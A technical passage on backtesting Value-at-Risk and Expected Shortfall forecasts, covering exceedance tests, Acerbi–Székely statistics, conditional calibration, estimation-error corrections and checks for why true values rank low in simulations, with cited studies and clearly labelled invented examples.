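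The choice between common joint losses may matter less than the length of the record. Bauer (2024), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts with the Model Confidence Set*, simulated comparisons using the AL, square-root and logistic losses and found no strong differences in the model confidence set's performance. Low power was a more serious problem. At the 1% level, with very fat tails and records of up to 1,000 days, the procedure eliminated the true model more often than it eliminated models that wrongly assumed normal shocks.

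Patton recommends telling forecasters in advance which loss will be used. If they know only the target, such as "the 5% VaR", they can't tell which errors matter most. Knowing the loss lets them adapt an imperfect model to it, although fitting with the same loss is not always best in a short sample. For daily returns with clearly negative ES forecasts and no known costs, FZ0 is a reasonable main loss, and a Murphy diagram can show whether the ranking depends on that choice.

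## Testing calibration instead of ranking by loss

The comparisons so far rank forecasts against each other. A calibration test instead evaluates one set of forecasts, usually by checking whether some average has the value it would have if the forecasts were correct.

### How many exceedances, and when

If VaR forecasts are correct, an exceedance occurs each day with probability α, whatever happened before. The number of exceedances in n days then has a binomial distribution with mean nα and variance nα(1 − α). Nolde and Ziegel point out that, for one-day forecasts, this requires almost no assumptions about the returns.

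Over 250 days, a correct 5% VaR has 12.5 exceedances on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4, and only 2.7% of such periods have 20 or more. Banking supervisors also count exceedances over 250 days, but for a 1% VaR. They rate up to four as green, five to nine as yellow and ten or more as red. A correct model falls outside the green zone 10.8% of the time, while a model with twice the intended exceedance rate is still rated green 44% of the time.

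Exceedances also should not cluster. A simple check multiplies 1{y ≤ q} − α on each day by its value on the day before and averages the products. If the forecasts are correct, this average has mean zero and a standard error of about α(1 − α)/√n. Suppose a 5% VaR is exceeded on 12 of 250 days, close to the expected 12.5, but four of those exceedances come the day after another. Correct forecasts would produce about 0.6 such pairs on average. The average product is 0.0137, or 4.6 standard errors above zero.

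But the normal approximation is poor for such rare events. When Nolde and Ziegel included lagged terms of this kind in a two-sided test of 1% VaR forecasts, the test rejected every method, including the true values.

### Z1 and Z2

Counting exceedances says nothing about their size. In 2014 Acerbi and Székely proposed two statistics for ES, which Gatta and colleagues write so that the correct value of each is 1. With N exceedances in n days,

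Z1 = (1/N) Σ y/e and Z2 = (1/(nα)) Σ y/e,

where both sums run over the exceedance days. Z1 is the average return on those days relative to the ES forecast. Z2 equals Z1 multiplied by N/(nα), the ratio of actual to expected exceedances, so it responds to their number as well as their size. Other papers subtract each statistic from 1, which makes the correct value 0.

A third statistic in Acerbi and Székely (2016), *Backtesting Risk Measures*, uses the adjusted return from the section on joint losses, q − (q − y)⁺/α. The average ratio of this adjusted return to the ES forecast should also be 1.

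Suppose a bank forecasts a VaR of −1.645 and an ES of −2.063 every day. Over 250 days, there are 15 exceedances, and the average return on those 15 days is −2.27. The standard errors below assume that returns are standard normal.

| Statistic | Correct value | Result | Standard error | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exceedances | 5% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.7 |
| Z1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
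| Z2 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| Adjusted-return ratio | 1 | 1.16 | 0.08 | 2.1 |

Z2 is furthest from 1 but provides the weakest evidence, because the number of exceedances varies so much by chance.

A wrong VaR also affects the statistics differently. If the bank reports the correct ES but a VaR of −1.80, the expected value of Z1 rises to 1.07 and that of Z2 falls to 0.77. The adjusted-return ratio rises only to 1.01, because its expected value is M(q)/(−e) and M(q) is flat around its minimum at the true VaR. A VaR error in either direction can only raise the ratio, which makes the ES forecast look slightly too mild. Acerbi and Székely consider this acceptable because the resulting bias is small and prudent.

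### The dispute over testing ES

The proof that ES is not elicitable raised doubts about whether banks could backtest it. The Basel Committee moved its capital requirement to ES but kept VaR for backtesting.

Acerbi and Székely object that elicitability matters for choosing between models, which requires only a relative scale. Validating a single model requires an absolute scale, such as a statistic with a known correct value.

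Fissler and colleagues agree that such tests do not need elicitability, but they reply that passing one proves little, because a model can be wrong in too many ways for anyone to know how likely the test is to detect the error. Nolde and Ziegel develop this argument. Both sides are right about the task they have in mind, so the disagreement is about what a regulator should require.

Testing does need identifiability, which means that some function of the forecast and the return must have an expected value of zero at the true value and nowhere else. ES is not identifiable on its own, by the same mixture argument that shows it is not elicitable. ES and VaR are identifiable together, and all three ES statistics above use the VaR forecast.

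By 2016 Acerbi and Székely had concluded that ES is not backtestable alone under their own definition, which also requires the expected value of the test function to increase with the forecast. A bank therefore has to test VaR first, for forecasts that are too high as well as too low. That test can rule out gross errors but can never confirm that the VaR is exact, so they were interested in a statistic that tolerates small VaR errors. To compute a p-value for that statistic, the bank has to store its whole forecast distribution every day, whereas a VaR test needs only one number.

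They also reject a rival test, developed separately by Costanzino and Curran and by Du and Escanciano. It averages exceedances over all levels between 0 and α, and the average should be α/2. A correct ES forecast can fail this test because it tests the shape of the whole tail. Suppose the forecast distribution is standard normal, but returns have a mean of −1.03 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The 5% ES is −2.063 under both distributions, yet the statistic averages about 3.9% instead of 2.5%.

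### Conditional calibration

Nolde and Ziegel place most of these tests in one framework. For VaR and ES, they start from two quantities:

V₁ = 1{y ≤ q} − α and V₂ = e − q + 1{y ≤ q}(q − y)/α.

If the forecasts are correct, both have mean zero given everything known before the day begins. They therefore still have mean zero after multiplication by any number h known in advance, such as that day's volatility forecast. Write z for the resulting product, or for a vector of several such products. The test statistic is

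T = n z̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ z̄,

where z̄ is the average of z and Ω̂ is the average of zz′. Under correct forecasts, T has approximately a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as z has entries.

The ES statistics fit this framework. The adjusted-return ratio minus 1 is the average of −V₂/e. Z2 − 1 is the average of a weighted sum of V₁ and V₂, with weights that depend only on the forecasts. Z1 tests another such sum, rescaled by the number of exceedances.

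The choice of h matters most for forecasts that ignore changing risk. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a daily standard deviation of either 0.5 or 1.5, everyone knows in advance which days will be calm and which turbulent. A constant VaR of −1.92 still has exceedances on 5% of days overall, but on about 10% of turbulent days and almost no calm ones. Suppose 250 days, half of them turbulent, contain 12 exceedances, all on turbulent days. With h = 1 every day, T for the VaR forecast is 0.02, close to its minimum of 0. With h = 1 on turbulent days and −1 on calm days, T is 12.6, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84.

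The test detects the problem only because h separates the two kinds of day. An analyst who used the day of the week instead would probably not reject the constant forecast. Using too many functions also causes problems, because it makes Ω̂ hard to estimate.

On the NASDAQ data described earlier, different choices of h led to opposite conclusions. One method fitted a GARCH model with normal shocks and estimated the tail separately. For its VaR and ES at 2.5%, the simple test with constant h gave a p-value of 0.261, but a test weighted by forecast volatility gave 0.015. For a fully parametric model with skewed t shocks, the p-values were 0.001 and 0.248, respectively. The joint losses ranked the method with the separate tail estimate first or second of six and the parametric model fifth. Nolde and Ziegel suggest that the weighted test is more sensitive to the distribution used in fitting the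 GARCH model, and the losses to how each method estimates the tail.

### What a pass can conceal

A p-value does not measure accuracy. In Nolde and Ziegel's simulation, the simple test gave the true VaR and ES at 2.5% a p-value of 0.131. Seven of the nine estimated methods had p-values of 0.65 or more, although the true values had the lowest loss. When forecasts are correct, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a high one is partly luck. Choosing by highest p-value would have selected a method that wrongly assumed symmetric shocks over the true values.

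Testing on the data used for fitting is even worse. The 5% quantile of 250 returns is the 13th lowest, so its exceedance rate in those data is always 5.2%. If the analyst also uses the sample ES, the adjusted-return ratio is exactly 1. Neither result depends on whether the following year resembles the past one.

### Estimation error in the tests

Even on held-out data, estimation error can distort standard tests, which treat the forecasts as if they came from known parameters. If an analyst estimates a VaR once and the estimate is slightly too high, it stays too high on every test day, so the excess exceedances do not average out.

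When a constant VaR is set to the sample quantile of R independent days and tested on P later days, the variance of the exceedance rate is α(1 − α)/P from chance in the test period plus α(1 − α)/R from estimating the quantile. The standard test includes only the first term.

| Estimation days | Test days | True variance relative to the assumed one | Rejections by a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
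| 2,500 | 500 | 1.2 | 7% |
| 500 | 500 | 2 | 17% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 6 | 42% |

A longer test period makes the problem worse, because the test becomes precise enough to detect the estimation error, which is then mistaken for a flaw in the model.

In *Backtesting Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in the Presence of Estimation Error*, Barendse, Kole and van Dijk (2019) derive a correction for Nolde and Ziegel's tests. When the parameters are estimated once, the correction adds (P/R)DCD′ to the variance, where C is R times the covariance matrix of the parameter estimates and D measures how much the expected value of z changes with each parameter. For VaR, D contains the density of returns at the forecast, which is hard to estimate in the tail.

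Rolling and expanding windows need an extra term, because a return that causes an exceedance also changes later estimates. In the constant-VaR example, this term exactly cancels the added variance when the window is expanding. With a rolling window as long as the test period, the true variance is two thirds of the assumed one, so the standard test rejects too rarely. After a run of exceedances, the estimated VaR falls, which makes further exceedances less likely.

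Barendse and colleagues simulated GARCH models estimated once on 500 or 2,500 days. Their nominal 5% tests rejected correct models up to 36% of the time, and rejection rates were highest with 500 estimation days and 2,500 test days. The correction reduced the highest rate to 15%. The corrected tests also detected wrong models less often, by at most 10 to 15 percentage points.

Even the uncorrected tests missed some important errors. When volatility rose only after falls in price and the forecasting model ignored this, the joint tests of VaR and ES had almost no power. A test for autocorrelation in Du and Escanciano's tail measure did best, but detected the error in at most 35% of samples. So the tail measure that Acerbi and Székely criticise as a test of ES can still help find a faulty volatility model.

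The correction also changed conclusions on real data. Barendse and colleagues tested 2.5% forecasts for the FTSE 100 from mid-2007 to mid-2009, using a GARCH model re-estimated on rolling windows of 500 days. The correction raised the p-value for the exceedance rate from 0.02 to 0.12 and the p-value for VaR and ES together from 0.06 to 0.19. Yet every model they considered had exceedances on at least 4.5% of days in this period. The corrected test shows that parameter uncertainty could explain the high exceedance rate. That makes the rate weak evidence against the model, but it does not make the forecasts adequate. A supervisor who cares about the forecasts a bank issued has reason to look at the uncorrected exceedance rate too.

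### Same-day estimates on 18 US stocks

Gatta and colleagues set aside the in-sample losses and judged their same-day estimates on real stocks by exceedance rates, tests based on Z1 and Z2, and next-day forecasts. Their data were minute-by-minute prices for eight bank stocks and ten large Nasdaq stocks, mostly from 1998 to 2020.

The next-day forecasts come from a first-order autoregression, which predicts tomorrow's VaR or ES from today's estimate. It was fitted on five years of estimates and scored on the following year. These forecasts use nothing from the day being scored, so the pinball loss and FZ0 are valid again.

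The table shows results for the Nasdaq stocks at the 5% level, with intraday returns sampled more often when volatility is high. Each Z test covers one stock in one year. The pinball losses are in thousandths.

| Estimate, intraday returns per day | Exceedances | Z1 rejections | Z2 rejections | Next-day pinball loss | Next-day joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DH, 39 | 2.8% | 19% | 58% | 1.853 | 1.224 |
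| DH, 130 | 2.3% | 28% | 67% | 1.801 | 1.204 |
| t-based, 39 | 3.5% | 17% | 32% | 1.812 | 1.183 |
| t-based with 21-day mean, 39 | 4.2% | 18% | 17% | 1.808 | 1.185 |
| t-based with 5-day mean, 39 | 5.5% | 10% | 8% | 1.843 | 1.217 |

The t-based methods do better than DH on most criteria, which supports the paper's main conclusion. But no version is best on every criterion. The 5-day mean has the best exceedance rate and the fewest rejections, but a higher next-day loss than the other t-based estimates. DH with 130 returns has the lowest next-day pinball loss of all the versions tested on these stocks, although its exceedance rate is less than half what it should be and Z2 rejects it in two thirds of cases.

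The good exceedance rate of the 5-day version probably results from two offsetting errors. A same-day estimate tends to fall when the return falls, which prevents some exceedances. The 5-day mean adds noise from earlier days, which creates new ones. For normal returns, independent noise with a fifth of the daily variance raises the exceedance rate of a correct 5% VaR to 6.7%. In the simulation with normal returns and 39 intraday returns, adding the 5-day mean raised the rate from 4.3% to 6.2% and moved the estimate much further from the truth. Hindsight therefore distorts exceedance rates for same-day estimates too, though less obviously than it distorts losses.

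DH's pinball loss may instead be low because its same-day VaR estimates are too severe. A next-day VaR has to allow for uncertainty about tomorrow's volatility, so it should be more severe than the average same-day VaR. In the example with calm and turbulent days, the same-day VaR averages −1.645, but the correct forecast is −1.92 if nobody knows which kind of day to expect. The autoregression largely preserves the average level of the estimates, so estimates that are too severe for today can produce forecasts that are about right for tomorrow.

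The lead is small, at 0.4% over the t-based version with a 21-day mean, and depends on the setting. For the bank stocks, a filtered t-based estimate with a 21-day mean had the lowest next-day pinball loss, at 1.848, compared with 1.859 for the best DH version. When Gatta and colleagues replaced the autoregression with an exponential average of past estimates, a DH version had the lowest 5% pinball loss in both groups of stocks. Under the joint loss, a t-based version was ahead in both groups with either forecasting method.

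The Z tests were most useful where DH's errors were largest. On the simulated series with fat tails and 39 intraday returns, DH had the lowest in-sample loss at the 5% level, but the Z1 test rejected it every time.

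## Finding out why the truth ranks low in a simulation

When the true values do not rank first in a simulation, the program may contain a mistake, or other forecasts may have scored better by luck, by using the scored data or by using more information. Five checks, done in order, separate these causes. This section applies them to an invented set of results.

The invented simulation covers 500 independent days. Each day's return is the sum of 78 intraday returns. As in an earlier example, it is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1.5. The two values are equally likely, and nobody knows at the opening which one applies. The "truth" is the correct 5% VaR at the opening, −1.923.

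| Entry (invented data) | Average pinball loss | Difference from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, −1.923 every day | 0.1352 | |
| Earlier constant, −2.10, from an older sample | 0.1340 | −0.0012 |
| Fitted constant, −2.15, the 5% quantile of these 500 returns | 0.1339 | −0.0013 |
| Variance-based VaR, from the same day's squared intraday returns | 0.1045 | −0.0307 |
| Scaled quantile (the DH method), from the same day's intraday returns | 0.0970 | −0.0382 |

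The truth comes last.

### Check 1: score every entry on new returns

The analyst keeps all the estimates fixed and draws new outcomes from the distribution that defines the truth. With a very large number of draws, or an exact formula for the expected loss, chance no longer affects the ranking, so the truth must come first under a strictly consistent loss.

In the invented simulation, each new outcome must be drawn with a new standard deviation as well as a new return, because the truth is calculated with neither known. The expected losses are then 0.1316 for the truth, 0.1325 for the earlier constant, 0.1330 for the fitted constant, 0.162 for the variance-based VaR and 0.163 for the scaled quantile. This exactly reverses the order, so the program, the loss and the value of the truth are all sound.

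If the truth still loses at this point, something is wrong with one of them. A quick test is to score a VaR of −1.645 and an ES of −2.063 on a few million standard normal draws. About 5% of the draws should fall at or below the VaR, and the average losses should be close to 0.103 for the pinball loss and 0.724 for FZ0. If G₂ has the wrong sign, a mistake described earlier, the average FZ0 loss will be close to −0.724 instead.

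If the program passes this test, the values it treats as true may be wrong. A common mistake is failing to rescale Student's t shocks to a variance of 1. With ν degrees of freedom, their variance is ν/(ν − 2). Storti and Wang (2020), in *Nonparametric Expected Shortfall Forecasting Incorporating Weighted Quantiles*, simulate GARCH returns with ten degrees of freedom and include the rescaling in their formulas for the true VaR and ES. Without it, both values would be 12% too severe. At their 2.5% level, that error raises the expected FZ0 loss by about 0.022, enough for a good estimate to rank ahead of the supposed truth.

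### Check 2: find out which estimates used the scored days

The analyst should record the latest data each entry used. The fitted constant used all 500 scored returns, and the two same-day estimates used the intraday returns that add up to the return being scored. Only the earlier constant used none of these returns.

Indirect use is easier to miss, for example when a program subtracts the full-sample mean from the returns or when someone chose a window length by looking at the results. A mechanical test is to change one day's simulated prices, rerun the program and check whether the estimate for that day changes. A genuine forecast for that day cannot change, although the estimates for later days may.

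An entry that used the scored days can beat the truth without being a better forecast, so its lead in average loss should be compared with the gain expected from fitting alone. For one fitted constant over 500 days, the formula from the section on fitted estimates gives an expected gain of 0.0008, and the gain exceeds 0.0031 in only 5% of samples. The fitted constant's lead of 0.0013 is therefore not unusual. In this sample, 31 returns fell at or below the true VaR instead of the expected 25, so the fitted constant came out lower than the true value.

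### Check 3: put a standard error on the paired difference

The earlier constant's lead cannot come from being fitted to the scored data, but chance is enough to explain it. The daily difference between its loss and the truth's has a standard deviation of 0.036, so the average difference over 500 days has a standard error of 0.0016. The lead of 0.0012 is less than one standard error, and the truth has the higher average loss in about 29% of such samples.

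With real data the analyst would have to stop there, but a simulation can be repeated. Each replication gives one average difference in loss, and the standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these averages divided by the square root of the number of replications. This also accounts for correlation between days within a replication. The earlier constant's expected loss is 0.0009 above the truth's, and with 200 replications the standard error is 0.0001, so the constant will almost certainly no longer rank ahead of the truth.

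A lead that vanishes with more replications was luck, but other leads persist. If the analyst refits the constant in each replication, for example, its average lead settles at 0.0008, with a standard error of about 0.0001. A lead that becomes more significant with more replications comes from the data the estimate used or from a mistake, so a very small p-value against the truth is not evidence that an estimate is good.

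### Check 4: compare the information behind the truth and the estimates

A simulation can contain several correct VaRs for the same day. The unconditional VaR is the quantile of returns over the long run. The VaR given past returns uses everything an observer could know when the market opens. The VaR given hidden volatility also uses the day's true standard deviation, which no observer can see.

In a GARCH model, past returns determine today's volatility once the parameters and the starting value are known. In models where volatility also has its own random shocks, the VaR given past returns differs from the VaR given today's volatility. In the invented simulation, days are independent, so past returns don't help predict the day's return, and the unconditional VaR is also the correct VaR given what is known at the opening. Given the day's standard deviation, however, the VaR is −0.822 or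 −2.467.

To see whether an estimate gained from knowing the volatility, the analyst keeps each day's standard deviation and redraws only the return. The truth's expected loss is still 0.132, but that of the variance-based VaR is now 0.104 and that of the scaled quantile is 0.106, so both gained from knowing the volatility. Neither beats the VaR given the day's standard deviation, which has an expected loss of 0.103.

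That VaR belongs in the table as a second true value. If it scores 0.1054 on the original 500 days, the variance-based VaR is only 0.0009 ahead of it, while the scaled quantile is 0.0084 ahead. The scaled quantile's extra lead came from including part of the day's return in the estimate, so it disappears when the return is redrawn.

The earlier constant beat the true values by luck, and the fitted constant beat them because it was fitted to the scored returns. The variance-based VaR won almost entirely because it measured the day's volatility. The scaled quantile won for that reason too, and gained a further 8% from hindsight. The variance-based VaR measures the day's risk better than the scaled quantile does, although the original table ranks it lower.

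The choice of truth also matters when no loss function is involved. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of estimating the 2.5% ES from 250 returns. The target is the unconditional ES, even for GARCH returns. This suits the paper's question of whether the standard estimators that banks apply to a fixed year of data produce enough capital. But an estimate that is severe because the past year was volatile then counts as wrong, even if the next day is likely to be volatile too.

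Their simulated test of capital coverage has the same feature. It adds the estimated reserve to a return from a separate path and finds the level at which the ES of the total is zero. Ideally, this level is 2.5%. For daily GARCH returns it was usually 5% to 6%. In market data, where the return immediately followed the estimation year, the median across twelve risk factors was between 3.2% and 4.0%, depending on the estimator. Aichele and colleagues conclude that realistic simulations need both changing volatility and fat tails. Part of the gap between the simulated and market results may also arise because a return from a separate path does not share the volatility of the estimation year.

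### Check 5: measure the numerical error in the truth

The true values in the invented simulation come from solving an equation, so their numerical error is negligible. Often there is no formula for the true values, as with the Student's t series in the simulation by Gatta and colleagues.

A simulated truth is the sample VaR and ES of N artificial returns. If the draws are independent and have finite variance in the lower tail, the standard error of the ES is approximately

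√{[tail variance + (1 − α)(VaR − ES)²] / (αN)},

where the tail variance is the variance of the returns at or below the VaR.

A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a 2.5% VaR of −3.18, a 2.5% ES of −5.04 and a tail variance of 9.68. In a simulation of 100,000 draws, the estimated ES is an average of only 2,500 draws. Its standard error is √[(9.68 + 0.975 × 3.45)/2,500], or 0.072, which is 1.4% of the ES. The table gives the standard error as a share of the 2.5% ES for other cases.

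| Distribution | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.4% | 0.43% | 0.14% |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.32% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4.5% | 1.4% | 0.45% |

The error grows quickly as the degrees of freedom approach two, where the variance becomes infinite and the formula fails. The series simulated by Gatta and colleagues have between two and four degrees of freedom. With tails this fat, it is more reliable to compute the true values in, say, 20 independent batches and check how much the results vary. Batches also help when the draws come from one long GARCH path and so depend on each other.

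This error usually has little effect on a ranking by loss. In the worked example, it raises the truth's expected FZ0 loss by 0.00015. But when volatility changes and the horizon is several days, the program may have to simulate the true values separately for each day, often with far fewer draws. With 1,000 draws for each day, the increase would be about 0.015, as large as the gap between the normal and t forecasts in the earlier examples.

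Numerical error can distort the estimates' distances from the truth more. Suppose two estimates each have a standard deviation of 10% of the true ES, and one averages 5% too severe and the other 5% too mild. They are equally far from the truth, but if the simulated value used as the truth is 2% too mild, their root mean squared errors appear to be 12.2% and 10.4%.

More draws do not remove every numerical error. Gatta and colleagues estimate ES by averaging two calculations, one of which is the mean of VaR at ten evenly spaced levels up to α. This mean leaves out the most extreme part of the tail. For a normal distribution at 5%, it gives −1.99 instead of −2.06, and for a power-law tail with exponent 3, it is about 11% too mild. Storti and Wang's simulations show the same problem. When they averaged VaRs at levels up to 2.5%, with the lowest level between 0.5% and 1.5% and no correction,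 the result missed a true ES of −1.74 by 0.11 to 0.28. A program that computed the true ES this way would favour estimates that understate ES.

Derivatives add another source of error, because the program has to value the position by simulation within each scenario. For the 1% ES of a call option, *A machine learning approach to portfolio pricing and risk management* (2020) used a benchmark with 1,000,000 scenarios and 100,000 inner simulations per scenario. With too few inner simulations, noise in the values spreads them out and tends to make ES too severe, however many scenarios there are.

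Sometimes the analyst can avoid computing the truth. Barrera, Crépey and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, draw two independent returns for each day from the same conditional distribution. Let p be the true probability of an exceedance on a given day. The mean of (p − α)² is then

P(both returns are exceedances) − 2α·P(one given return is an exceedance) + α².

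In the invented simulation, the constant VaR of −1.923 has an exceedance probability of almost 0 on calm days and 10% on turbulent ones. Both returns are exceedances with probability 0.005, so the formula gives 0.005 − 0.005 + 0.0025 = 0.0025. The square root, 5 percentage points, is the typical error in the exceedance probability. A similar formula estimates the distance from the true ES, provided the VaR forecast is accurate.

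### Distance from the truth and excess loss

A simulation can measure both an estimate's distance from the truth and its excess loss on new returns. These two measures can rank estimates differently.

Suppose everyone knows which days are calm and which are turbulent, and the standard deviations are still 0.5 on calm days and 1.5 on turbulent ones. Forecast A is exact on calm days and 0.3 too low on turbulent ones. Forecast B is exact on turbulent days and 0.2 too low on calm ones.

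| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared distance from the true VaR | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Expected excess pinball loss | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| Error on the affected days, as a share of VaR | 12% | 24% |

B is closer to the truth but has the higher loss. Returns are three times as dense around the VaR on calm days, so an error of a given size changes the exceedance probability more on those days. Barrera and colleagues prove that the excess pinball loss lies between c/2 and C/2 times the mean squared distance between the forecast and the true VaR, where c and C are the lowest and highest densities of returns between the two. Distance and loss can therefore rank two forecasts differently only if their mean squared distances differ by less than a factor of C/c.

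Distance from the true value is the natural criterion for measuring a risk, as with same-day estimates or a capital figure. The analyst must choose which value counts as true, and the criterion penalises any departure from it, even one based on better information. Excess loss is the natural criterion for forecasts, because comparisons on real data estimate it. Relative distances are often more useful than absolute ones when volatility varies, and in this example they agree with the loss.

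Distances also allow a rough reconstruction of a missing excess loss. Patton and colleagues give the second derivatives of the expected FZ0 loss. For normal returns with mean zero, they imply that small errors raise the expected loss by about

½[(VaR error / standard deviation)² + (ES error / ES)²].

For the distances in the simulation by Gatta and colleagues (5% level, 39 normal intraday returns), this gives a loss on new returns about 0.07 higher than that of the true values for DH, and about 0.03 higher for the plain t-based method. In the published same-day comparison, DH's loss was 0.12 lower than that of the true values.

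### What a simulation study should report

A reader can make most of these checks if the study reports four results for each method: its distance from the true values, its expected excess loss on new data, its average loss alongside that of the true values, and the standard error of the difference between those two averages. All four should come from many replications. The study should also say what information the true values are based on and how they were computed, with a numerical standard error if they were simulated.

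We can see the problem with same-day losses only because Gatta and colleagues report the distances and include a row for the true values. But they simulated only one ten-year series for each process, and they did not score the estimates on redrawn returns. In the GARCH simulation described earlier, Nolde and Ziegel scored the true values and the estimates on 5,000 later days. That is a good design for forecasts, but it also uses a single long series.

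Aichele and colleagues used a million samples for each model and estimator, so sampling error in their averages is small. They also split the distance into parts. For independent daily returns, giving the worst return more weight reduced the average understatement of ES but increased the root mean squared error, so no estimator was best on both. With overlapping ten-day returns, the ordinary sample ES understated the true ES by 6.7% on average, even for normal returns. A single distance would not have shown the direction of that error, which matters most for capital. None of their nine measures is a consistent loss, so the study does not rank the estimators as forecasts. They take the true ES from a large independent simulation where no formula for it exists, but their account of the design does not give the simulation's size or standard error.

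Storti and Wang ran 1,000 replications and compared their forecasts with the correct target, the VaR and ES given past returns. They describe the results as mean absolute deviations, but the VaR figure of 0.0019 is too small for that. Even a single constant quantile estimated from 1,900 such returns would have a standard error of about 0.05. The figures are almost certainly differences between the average forecast and the average true value, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. They therefore measure bias and are a poor guide to how far a typical forecast is from the truth. With 1,000 replications, a bias of 0.0019 is only about one standard error from zero.
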